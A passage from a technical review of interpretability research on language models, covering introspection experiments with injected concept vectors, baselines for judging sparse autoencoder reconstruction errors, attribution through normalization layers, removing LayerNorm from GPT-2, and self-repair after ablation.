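In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 detected abstract nouns such as "justice" more often than other kinds of words at strength 2, but the vectors for those nouns may have been longer.

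Scale may explain part of the contrast between Claude and Llama 3.1 8B. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) suggest in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that larger models may not have the bias towards "yes". But in Llama, the push towards "yes" was strong only in the earliest layers. It averaged 1.65 logits at layer 0 and 0.49 at layer 4, and was slightly negative from layer 8 on. The same coefficients were also weaker relative to the residual stream norm in later layers. At a norm of 35, the average Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in this model, a coefficient of 5 gives a relative strength of only 0.14.

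The yes-or-no experiment on Llama may therefore never have included a strong injection at the depth where Lindsey found the effect. It shows that the detections in early layers were spurious, but not that only larger models can make real ones. The same problem affects the finding that localization works only in early layers, because the largest coefficient in that experiment was 20, which would be a relative strength of only 0.57 at a norm of 35.

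Other differences between models have little to do with injection strength. The document that helped Qwen 32B reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, mainly because Llama then reported an injection in 97 percent of trials without one. The coefficient can't cause those errors, because nothing was added in those trials. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each model to give the best results with concepts, so an unsuitable shared coefficient can't explain why Gemma located more concepts than Qwen.

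### Naming the concept

A model can detect an injection without identifying its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could report an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". This would explain why random and reversed vectors sometimes led Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought and then name an apparently arbitrary word.

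A correct name is only weak evidence of detection while the vector is still present, because steering towards a concept makes the model more likely to name it whether or not the model detects it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the vector and asking the model for the concept's number in a shuffled list of nine. The state near the end of the model contained 1.05 bits of information about the right choice with the explanatory document and 1.66 bits with the best prompt, out of a possible 3.17.

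Most of the success came from a few concepts. With the explanatory document, the method identified "programming" in 99.7 percent of cases and "cats" in 0.4 percent, and it also chose "programming" when many other concepts had been injected. Information about the injected concept persists after the injection, which a general reaction to disturbance can't explain. But a trace of the concept could make its number more likely without the model recognizing that anyone had injected it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

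### Verdicts by type of claim

| Claim | Verdict | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Models report injected concepts only because the vectors are long | Falls in the models tested with random vectors | Vectors of equal length may not be equally disruptive |
| Models detect only meaningful concepts | Falls | Detecting noise may require altering many tokens or layers |
| A rise in "yes" shows detection | Falls in Llama 3.1 8B, holds in Opus 4.1, partly holds in Qwen 32B | Uncertain questions also shift in Qwen |
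| Models can locate an injection | Holds for several open models | Later layers may not have had strong enough injections |
| Models can identify the injected concept | Holds for some concepts and prompts | A lingering trace of the concept could produce the right answer |

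## Whether sparse autoencoder errors are unusually harmful

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared these errors with random changes of the same length, a control also common in introspection experiments. He found that the errors changed a model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, which suggested that autoencoders lose something particularly important to the model's predictions. Later work confirmed the measurement but questioned whether random directions are a fair comparison.

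### The original comparison

Gurnee tested autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, running the experiment on about 2 million tokens of text. One layer at a time, Gurnee replaced the activation at every token with its reconstruction. The comparison runs replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. Gurnee then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

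The gap appeared at every layer. The whole distribution of effects had shifted, so a few extreme tokens did not cause the gap. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random change on that token's prediction, so accumulated errors from many tokens did not cause it either. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

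Reconstructions also tend to be shorter than the original activations, which could have caused the gap. Gurnee tested this by shrinking the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction and, separately, by stretching the reconstruction to the original length. Gurnee concluded that the shorter length was not responsible. This fits the algebra of pre-norm models, in which a small change in length alone has little effect.

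A reconstruction and a random vector at the same distance from the original activation can also lie at slightly different angles to it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, were about 10 percent shorter than the activations. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the reconstruction points 25.8 degrees away from the original. A random step as long as the error, taken perpendicular to the original, turns it by 23.6 degrees. If KL divergence grows with the square of the angle, this difference explains only a factor of 1.2 in the KL gap. Gurnee also tried random vectors with the same cosine to the original as the reconstruction, and the gap remained.

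### Equal distance is not equal treatment

A model can be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, write the KL divergence caused by a small addition as approximately

½c² vᵀFv,

where v is a direction of length 1, c is the length added along it, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Two additions of equal length have the same c but can have very different values of vᵀFv.

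A factor of 4 can arise simply because the model's predictions are insensitive to most directions. Suppose the predictions of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, respond equally to 192 directions and not at all to the rest. On average, a random vector has a quarter of its squared length in those 192 directions, so an error of the same length that lies entirely within them has four times the effect.

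Reconstruction errors contain structure of this kind. Engels and colleagues used a linear map from the original activation to predict between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors of Gemma 2 autoencoders, whereas random noise would be unpredictable. Much of the error is therefore content from the activation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and losing content should harm a model more than adding noise in directions the model hardly uses.

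Engels and colleagues also found no part of the error that was especially harmful for its size. When they added either the predictable or the unpredictable part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the damage fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the predictable part may have helped slightly more.

### Perturbations that subtract the original

A more realistic comparison uses directions in which activations vary. In 2024 Heimersheim and Jake Mendel moved GPT-2 activations towards either other real activations or random points drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The covariance describes how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The output changed sooner when they moved towards a real activation than when they moved towards a random point.

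*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) repeated this at layer 1 with 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The final layer's activations changed fastest at an average distance of 20.6 for perturbations towards real activations and 26.2 for perturbations towards covariance-matched points.

These movements are hard to compare with an ordinary addition. Moving x a fraction t of the way to a target y gives

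x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty,

which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. If x and y are perpendicular and both have length 100, the halfway point is 70.7 from x, has a length of 70.7 and points 45 degrees away from x. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 70.7 to x instead produces a vector of length 122 that points only 35.3 degrees away. At the same distance, the movement that subtracts x causes a larger turn and leaves less of the original content.

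### Better baselines for GPT-2

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) therefore separates directions that include the original activation from those that don't. In the table, x is the original activation, y is a real activation from elsewhere in the text, and c is a random point with matched mean and covariance.

| Baseline | Direction | Subtracts x |
|---|---|---|
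| Isotropic | Uniformly random | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | c − x | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | No |
| Real difference | y − x | Yes |
| Real mixture | y₁ − y₂ | No |

They scaled these directions to the same lengths and added them to the residual stream. On average, the differences changed predictions the most and isotropic directions the least. Real and covariance-matched mixtures fell in between, with nearly the same effect as each other.

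Lee and Heimersheim infer that subtracting x influenced the earlier advantage of real activations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the covariance-matched differences also subtract x. Moving towards a real activation also brings the model closer to a state that normally occurs in it, while a mixture subtracts features that the original may not contain.

When they repeated Gurnee's comparison, reconstructions still changed predictions much more than isotropic steps of the same length. With either mixture as the baseline, its average effect was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal for autoencoders with different levels of sparsity. Agreement varied considerably at other layers. The forum version, which Lee posted as Daniel (2024), lists possible reasons for this variation, including the baseline, the autoencoders and the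 layers themselves.

The evidence suggests that most of the apparent abnormality in GPT-2 came from comparing structured errors with unstructured noise. Engels and colleagues say the gap disappeared, but that is too strong given the variation between layers.

Lee and Heimersheim's results for end-to-end autoencoders also show why distance is a poor measure of harm. These autoencoders are trained to minimize the change in the model's predictions instead of the distance between activation and reconstruction. Their errors were longer than those of ordinary autoencoders but changed the predictions less. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply.

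### How much the direction matters

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the length of a random perturbation correlated only weakly with the resulting change in loss. Perturbations of the same length could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. The gradient of the loss predicted the effect better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

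This is good evidence that length alone is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that some directions are a thousand times as important as others. A small step changes the loss by roughly the dot product of the step and the gradient, which can be close to zero by chance. Among 500 random directions, the largest change would typically be more than a thousand times the smallest even if nothing else distinguished them.

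Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a measure less affected by this problem. They rotated activations at an early layer, keeping their length fixed, and took the median effect over 30 prompts. Measured by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive ones.

They also tested whether features have an advantage that covariance can't explain. For pairs of directions, they measured how far each direction, and mixtures of the two, had to turn the activation to produce a set change in a late layer. If the model responds only to the total size of a change, after adjusting for its sensitivity to each direction, the results fit an exponent of 2. An exponent above 2 means that mixtures have to turn the activation further than the pure directions do.

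| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Mean exponent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between concepts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Averages of differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

Averages of random differences are the strictest control because they come from real activations but don't represent a consistent concept. The exponent for autoencoder features is clearly higher than for this control, but the practical difference for a pair is small. With an exponent of 2.28, an equal mixture needs a push only about 4 percent larger than a pure direction does. An autoencoder error that consists of one missing feature could therefore be slightly more harmful than an equally long error spread over several features. This is an inference, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim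 did not test reconstruction errors.

### A small total error can hide a large one

The usual score for an autoencoder is the share of the activations' variance that it reproduces. Massive activations can make this score misleading, because they put most of the variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on ten models and measured the error outside that direction separately.

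If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. In GPT-2, w was 0.97, so an autoencoder that explained 99.6 percent of the total variance missed about 14 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96 percent of the total missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

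This helps explain why an error that looks negligible can noticeably damage predictions, but it doesn't explain Gurnee's factor of 2 to 4.5, which came from comparing changes of equal absolute length.

Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage from inserting the reconstruction by up to 44 percent, so some of the harm came from how ordinary autoencoders handle the dominant direction. The error outside that direction fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models tested, so the method leaves most of the error in place.

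The dominant direction can also make individual features look more important than they are. Ordinary autoencoders often split this direction among dozens of features whose other components cancelled out. Removing one of them upset the cancellation and raised the loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, so many of them were probably artifacts of the training run rather than distinct parts of the model's computation.

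### When every random direction looks typical

Matching the covariance corrects for unused directions, but it can make the random draws too similar to one another. If one direction holds most of the variance, most draws point nearly along it or directly opposite it, so the baseline doesn't represent the variety of activations as intended. When that direction holds 97 percent of the variance, half of the draws have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with it.

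In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes how this affected a study of moral concepts and refusal. The study tested whether a direction lay in a three-dimensional subspace associated with moral content. It measured how much of the direction's length fell within the subspace and compared the result with those for covariance-matched random directions.

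One dimension held 59 percent of the residual variance in Qwen2.5 7B, and another held 32 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The 95th percentile of the random directions' overlap with the moral subspace was 0.92 in Qwen, so a real overlap of 0.8 would not have stood out. In Llama it was 0.36, so a strong overlap could still be detected. Cosines between pairs of directions were affected in both models, with 95th percentiles of 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama.

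The share held by one dimension understates the problem, because the dominant direction can combine several dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effective number of dimensions with the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. It equals the full number of dimensions if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single axis holds everything. The raw values were 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo 3 7B.

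Lee and Heimersheim's covariance baseline could have had this fault. They perturbed every token position and do not mention leaving the first token out of the covariance. Kaleem's measurements of norms in GPT-2 small imply that including the first token of each 128-token sequence would put roughly 90 percent or more of the variance along one direction. But only 1.6 percent of randomly chosen pairs include a first token, so most real mixtures would avoid that direction. The close agreement between the two mixtures suggests that the covariance baseline was not badly distorted.

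Leaving out the first token isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan found that doing so reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share in Qwen2.5 7B remained 99.7 percent.

### Standardizing each dimension

Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before computing both the directions being tested and the random ones. The standard deviations come from activations at matching positions, excluding attention-sink tokens. Every dimension then has the same variance, so a single huge dimension can't dominate. The participation ratio rose from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

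As a check, Reblitz-Richardson applied the same procedure to OLMo 3, where the largest dimension held only 1.4 percent of the variance. The conclusions were the same with and without standardization. Standardization therefore did not distort the results for a model that didn't need it, but this check can't confirm that the standardized results for Qwen and Llama are right.

A second repair, which removes every dimension with more than 5 percent of the variance, disagreed with standardization in one test. After standardization, the refusal direction overlapped with the moral subspace by 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the controls. With the large dimensions removed, its overlap was 0.21, but the controls' was 0.45 to 0.55. The refusal direction therefore looked related to moral content only after standardization. Because standardization can also erase real differences between dimensions, Reblitz-Richardson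 recommends measuring at a different token position or with a different prompt format when the two repairs disagree.

Standardization also fails when the activations vary in only a few directions but no single dimension dominates the variance. At the token just before OLMo 3's answer, the participation ratio was 14.7 and the largest dimension held 0.2 percent of the variance. Directions known to represent moral content had overlaps of 0.40 to 0.47 with the moral subspace, below the random baseline's 95th percentile of 0.557. Standardizing lowered that percentile only to 0.52. Because the test missed directions that should have passed, a low score for any other direction at that token would have been weak evidence that it did not represent moral content.

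### What each baseline can show

A baseline can also be too similar to the vector under test. In Qwen3 14B, Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy steering vector with three kinds of random direction, adjusting the coefficients so that each caused about the same KL divergence on unrelated text. The steering vector shifted the model's answers by 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of the shift was 2.35 for isotropic random directions and 3.84 for random directions within the main subspace of the activations.

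For vectors built from the same contrasting examples with randomly reversed signs, it was 4.12. But a quarter of these vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that exceeded its effect all had cosines above 0.8. The narrow gap is weak evidence against the steering vector because the strongest controls were very similar to it.

Matching KL divergence on unrelated text makes sense for steering experiments, which measure a particular behaviour, but it would defeat the purpose of Gurnee's test, where KL divergence is the outcome.

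| Baseline of equal length | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | A vector has more effect than unstructured noise | Most of its directions may hardly matter to the model |
| Covariance-matched | A vector has more effect than typical variation | Fails if a few directions hold most of the variance |
| Difference between two other real activations | An error is worse than a realistic change in content | Subtracts features the original may not contain |
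| Same examples with random signs | The labels add something to a steering vector | Some draws may nearly match the vector |

In GPT-2, Gurnee's measurement holds when autoencoder errors are compared with isotropic noise, but the broader claim that these errors are unusually harmful is supported only by a difference at some layers. For newer models, the most informative test would compare reconstruction errors with differences between real activations at similar positions, exclude tokens with massive activations, and report the results layer by layer.

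## Crediting components for a prediction when the normalization scale is held fixed

The final residual vector is a sum of the components' outputs, but the final normalization prevents researchers from dividing a token's score exactly among those components. This is because a component can raise or lower the score through the shared scale alone, without writing anything towards or against that token. How much treating the scale as constant distorts the result depends on the model's design and the researcher's question.

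### Two measures of a contribution

Write r for the final residual vector, c for the part that one component added, and W for the unembedding. The component's direct effect is

DE(c) = Norm(r)W − Norm(r − c)W,

where the second term uses a new normalization scale, computed without c. The effect is "direct" because it leaves out any change in what later layers compute. Direct logit attribution keeps the original scale s(r):

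DLA(c) = (γ ⊙ c/s(r))W.

In a model with LayerNorm, c also loses its mean first.

A vector with two entries shows the difference. Suppose that normalization only divides a vector by its length, with no gain or other constants. Suppose also that r is (3, 4), that a component wrote (3, 0), and that a token's score is the second entry of the normalized vector. Since r has length 5, the token scores 0.8. Attribution divides (3, 0) by 5 and gives the component a credit of 0. Without the component, the vector is (0, 4), which normalizes to (0, 1), and the score rises to 1.0. The component's direct effect is therefore −0.2, entirely because it made the vector longer.

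For a token with unembedding vector w (with the gain folded in), an original scale s and a new scale s′, the two measures are related by

DE(c) = c·w/s + (r − c)·w × (1/s − 1/s′).

The first term is the attribution. The second is the score from everything else, multiplied by the change in 1/scale. In the example, this second term equals 4 × (1/5 − 1/4), or −0.2.

This second term can be small or large for components of the same length. Suppose a component is 5 percent as long as r and the other components contribute a score of 15. If the component is perpendicular to the sum of the others, removing it shortens the vector by about 0.1 percent and shifts their score by 0.02. If it has a cosine of 0.3 with r, removing it shifts their score by 0.21. Attribution is therefore less reliable for components whose outputs align with the existing stream, as those of later layers in Llama 3.1 70B tend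 to do.

Unlike direct effects, the credits from direct logit attribution add up to the score. The table completes the example with a second component that wrote (0, 4). Its last column estimates the direct effect from the derivative of the normalization.

| Component | Attribution | Direct effect | Linear estimate of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.288 |
| (0, 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
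| Sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The linear estimates always add up to zero, because shrinking all components by the same percentage leaves the normalized vector unchanged. They describe how the score responds to small changes and can't serve as shares of the score. Attribution with the scale held fixed gives shares and takes only one run of the model, but a share doesn't predict what happens when the component is missing.

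*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) simplifies the linear estimate further to score attention heads. It replaces the derivative with the identity matrix, which also drops the division. If the unembedding already includes the gain, this ranks the heads at one token in the same order as direct logit attribution, because they all share a divisor. Summing these scores over several tokens would give more weight to tokens with long final vectors.

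### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The two measures would be identical in a model whose normalization divided every input by the same constant. Ordinary attribution has a weaker requirement. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that treating the standard deviation as a constant makes LayerNorm linear "without changing the computational result". That is true because each token keeps its own standard deviation, and the analysis only ignores how it depends on the activations. Giving all tokens the same standard deviation changes what the model computes.

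Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, was the first to replace LayerNorm's scale with a constant in GPT-2 Small. Replacing the scale in every layer at once broke the model irreparably, and the loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN. Replacing it in one layer at a time, with some fine-tuning in between, worked. The first token and the end-of-text token needed a separate, larger constant until near the end of the procedure, because their norms are much larger. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, compared with 2.966 for a model that kept LayerNorm and had the same fine-tuning.

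Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They first removed the normalization before each MLP, working up through the layers. They then removed the normalizations before attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. They treated the inputs to attention's queries and keys separately from the inputs to its values, which made training more stable. At each removal, they set the constant to the current average standard deviation, since the average drifts during fine-tuning.

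The table shows how much higher the loss was without LayerNorm than in control models that kept LayerNorm and were fine-tuned for the same number of steps. The Pile is more varied than OpenWebText, and its filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | OpenWebText, against control | Filtered Pile, against control | Filtered Pile, against original |
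|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | +0.067 | +0.065 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | +0.025 | +0.063 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | +0.014 | +0.009 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | +0.025 | +0.017 | +0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm worsens performance only slightly, and in GPT-2 Large most of the decline from the original model on the filtered Pile came from fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the controls, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small lasting benefit, perhaps partly through neurons that adjust the model's confidence by changing the final scale.

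The LayerNorm-free models are good substitutes for GPT-2 on ordinary text but not on every input. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the median was only slightly higher. Fewer than one in a thousand tokens account for almost all of the difference, so the average loss on those tokens must be above 100,000. Such extreme losses can probably arise because dividing by a constant does not limit the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding.

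Heimersheim took the small loss as evidence that treating LayerNorm as linear "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". The results support only the weaker conclusion that a language model can do nearly as well without the division. The original GPT-2 may still use the division in important ways, since it stops working when the scales become constants and recovers only after its weights change.

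### Errors of about half the effect

Baroni and colleagues computed each attention head's attribution and its direct effect in GPT-2 Small, based on the score of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They measured the attribution error as the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average size of the direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95 percent interval |
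|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30 to 66% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39 to 75% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0 to 0% |

The result is zero because the second term in the formula for the direct effect vanishes when s and s′ are equal. This confirms that the final normalization is the only source of the error. The intervals for the other two models overlap so much that the difference between 49 and 58 percent may be due to chance.

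An error half the size of the effect is too large for researchers to report an attribution as the result of removing a head. It is less of a problem for the more common use of attribution, finding the few heads that matter most for a task. The averages don't show whether the ranking of heads changed, and a head that writes strongly towards the correct token can stand out under both measures.

The error could also be smaller in studies that compare two tokens. A change of scale multiplies the whole score, including any part that all tokens share, which has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose the other components give two tokens scores of 50 and 48, and removing a head shrinks the scale by 1 percent. Each score rises by about 0.5, but the difference between them rises by only 0.02. The 49 percent figure is for single scores, so repeating the measurement with score differences would show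 how well it applies to the many studies that use them.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Researchers have also blamed LayerNorm for errors in attribution patching, a fast substitute for activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every site. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the gradient at each site by the change in activation:

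estimated effect = ∇f(a) · (a_clean − a),

where f is the measure of the model's output, a is the activation in the run to be patched, and a_clean is the activation to copy in.

There are good reasons to suspect that LayerNorm makes attribution patching less accurate. The gradient through LayerNorm does not capture changes along the residual vector, and it is accurate only for small changes, whereas patching replaces a whole vector. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity".

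Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts that GPT-2 Small has to complete with the correct one of two names. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and compared the estimates with the true patching results. The model without LayerNorm had about the same errors as the fine-tuned control, but its errors should have been much smaller if LayerNorm were the main problem. Its average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so it did very slightly worse than the control.

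LayerNorm is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle on this task. The estimate also passes through other nonlinearities, namely the attention patterns and MLP activation functions of every later layer. Direct logit attribution passes through only the final normalization, so removing LayerNorm eliminates its error.

Despite this result, LayerNorm may still contribute to the error in the original model. Without normalization, the length of the residual vector affects the inputs to the attention and MLP sublayers, so their nonlinearities may cause larger errors that hide an improvement. Fine-tuning also changed the weights. A more direct test would keep the original GPT-2 and hold every normalization scale at its unpatched value, both in the patched runs and in the gradient. Any error that disappeared would be due to the changing scales. The existing experiment covers only one task in the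 smallest GPT-2, but it is enough to reject the claim that removing LayerNorm will generally fix attribution patching.

### Attribution in reordered-norm models

In OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, holding the final scale fixed is not enough, because these models also normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. An attribution that uses a head's raw output therefore credits the head with a vector that the model never added.

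This is why the contributions Reblitz-Richardson measured in OLMo 3 7B added up to 3.05 times the true total before the correction and 0.9999 times after it. The measurements covered every attention head, every MLP and the embedding, along a direction associated with refusal.

The correction uses the fact that normalization is linear once its scale is known. Let x be the sum of all the heads' outputs in a layer at one token. The model adds g ⊙ x to the stream, where

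g = γ/√(mean(x²) + ε).

Because x is a sum, g ⊙ x is the sum of g ⊙ x_h over the heads h. Multiplying each head's raw output by g therefore gives its exact share of what the layer added. The scale must come from the combined output x, because normalizing each head's output separately would give the wrong answer. The MLP outputs must be rescaled in the same way, using their own gains and scales.

Dividing all the original contributions by 3.05 would have corrected their total but not the individual values, because g differs between sublayers. Suppose an attention layer writes 10 units along a direction before normalization and an MLP writes 5, and normalization then multiplies the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.6. The true contributions are 2 and 3, so the MLP's share is 60 percent instead of 33 percent. In OLMo 3, the correction raised the MLPs' share from 0.23 to 0.384. The correction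 can also change the ranking of heads within one layer, because g has a different value for each entry of the vector.

When the error occurred, the existing check only required the sum to be at least 0.90 times the true total. That catches a missing component, but leaving out a division usually makes the sum too large, so a ratio of 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. This can still miss errors that cancel, such as attention contributions that are too large and MLP contributions that are too small. A stricter check compares each sublayer's corrected output with the vector the model actually added. The code for the correction passes a numerical test to within one part in a billion.

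The threefold error comes from one OLMo model and one direction, so the error could be larger or smaller in other cases. But the architecture causes it, so any model that normalizes sublayer outputs, including Gemma 2 and GLM-4, needs the correction.

The corrected values are still shares computed at a fixed scale. Suppose two heads in a layer have the raw outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and normalization scales their sum to length 1. Each head then contributes 0.71 along its own axis. Without the first head, the layer would add (0, 1), so the second head's contribution would rise from 0.71 to 1. Removing a head in a reordered-norm model therefore changes the other heads' contributions in that layer, before any later layer runs.

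### Why circuit tracing freezes the scale

Circuit tracing extends attribution from the final prediction to the steps inside the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with transcoders, networks similar to sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP's output using a small number of active features. They then draw a graph for a single prompt, in which an arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first contributed to the second's activation.

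If a source feature s has activation a_s, its arrow to a target feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s w(s → t),

where w depends on the model's weights and on the prompt. To make these weights well defined, Ameisen and colleagues freeze both the attention patterns and the normalization scales at the values from the original run. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, just as direct logit attributions add up to a score.

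*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar method. The researchers run the model on the prompt and treat the attention patterns and normalization scales as constants, so that no gradient passes through them. A backward pass from one target then gives the weights of all the arrows into it. After repeating this for the other targets, they keep the features that account for 80 percent of the total influence and the arrows that account for 98 percent. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also holds these quantities constant to trace how the information that a probe detects builds up across layers.

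The graph shows where each feature's input came from, given the normalization scales on this prompt. With the scales held fixed, the contributions add up, which they would not do if the scale were recomputed separately for each source. This is convenient when there are millions of possible arrows. The graph does not show what set the scales, or how they would change if a source were missing.

In the two-entry example, the graph would have no arrow from the component that wrote (3, 0) to a target feature that depends on the second entry, even though removing that component raises the target's input from 0.8 to 1.0. Pruning would then delete the component from the graph, unless it mattered through another path.

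This omission could matter if models suppress old information by adding longer vectors to the residual stream, as Heimersheim and Turner suggested for GPT-2. Such suppression works only through the normalization scale, so no arrow in the graph represents it. Ameisen and colleagues discuss the same hypothesis and found exponential norm growth in their 18-layer model. Most individual features are probably too small to change the scale much, but large groups of features, or a whole sublayer, are more likely to do so.

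Their tests suggest that the graphs predict which features matter better than they predict the size of an effect. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the linearized version, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement worsened over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions.

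Ameisen and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the missing normalization causes the errors in size. Suppose an experimenter adds a perpendicular vector twice as long as the stream. With the scale frozen, its normalized length is 2 in units of the original stream. The real model divides by the new, larger scale, which reduces this to 0.89. A linearized model doesn't make this reduction, so an excess at one layer can grow at the next. Attention patterns can't explain the difference, because the researchers froze them in both models.

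Freezing the scales probably doesn't fully explain the errors in size, however. The errors were worse for transcoders with more features, even though the scales were frozen for all of them, so the transcoders' own errors must also contribute. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with the normalization restored in the linearized model, which would show how much of the error comes from freezing the scales.

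An intervention can reveal effects that the graph omits only if the model recomputes its normalization scales afterwards. However, removing a large output shrinks the final scale and strengthens every other component's path to the prediction (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026), which can make other components appear to compensate for the loss. Freezing the scales during the intervention removes this effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) repeated its ablations in GPT-2 Small with the original scales and found that most of the extra contribution from backup heads remained.

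## Whether later layers repair an ablation

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, the output often changes less than the component's contribution would suggest. They usually attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers respond to the ablation by partly compensating for it. If so, an ablation can make a component look unimportant even though the intact model relies on it. But the final normalization can also compensate for part of the missing contribution, without any response from later layers.

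McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues made the best-known case for self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a person plays. They calculated each layer's direct logit attribution for the most probable next token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that token's logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the attribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because later layers would also lose information they needed.

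In their examples, removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the others hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Normalization can't explain this pattern, because rescaling multiplies every layer's contribution by the same factor. It can still explain part of the gap between attribution and ablation.

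### A shorter vector raises the remaining scores

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalization divides it by its length of 5, and a token's score is the first entry of the result. A component that wrote (1, 0) has an attribution of 0.2. Ablating the component leaves (2, 4), which has a length of 4.47, so the score falls from 0.6 to 0.447. This drop of 0.153 is almost a quarter smaller than the attribution, even though the example has no later layers to repair the ablation.

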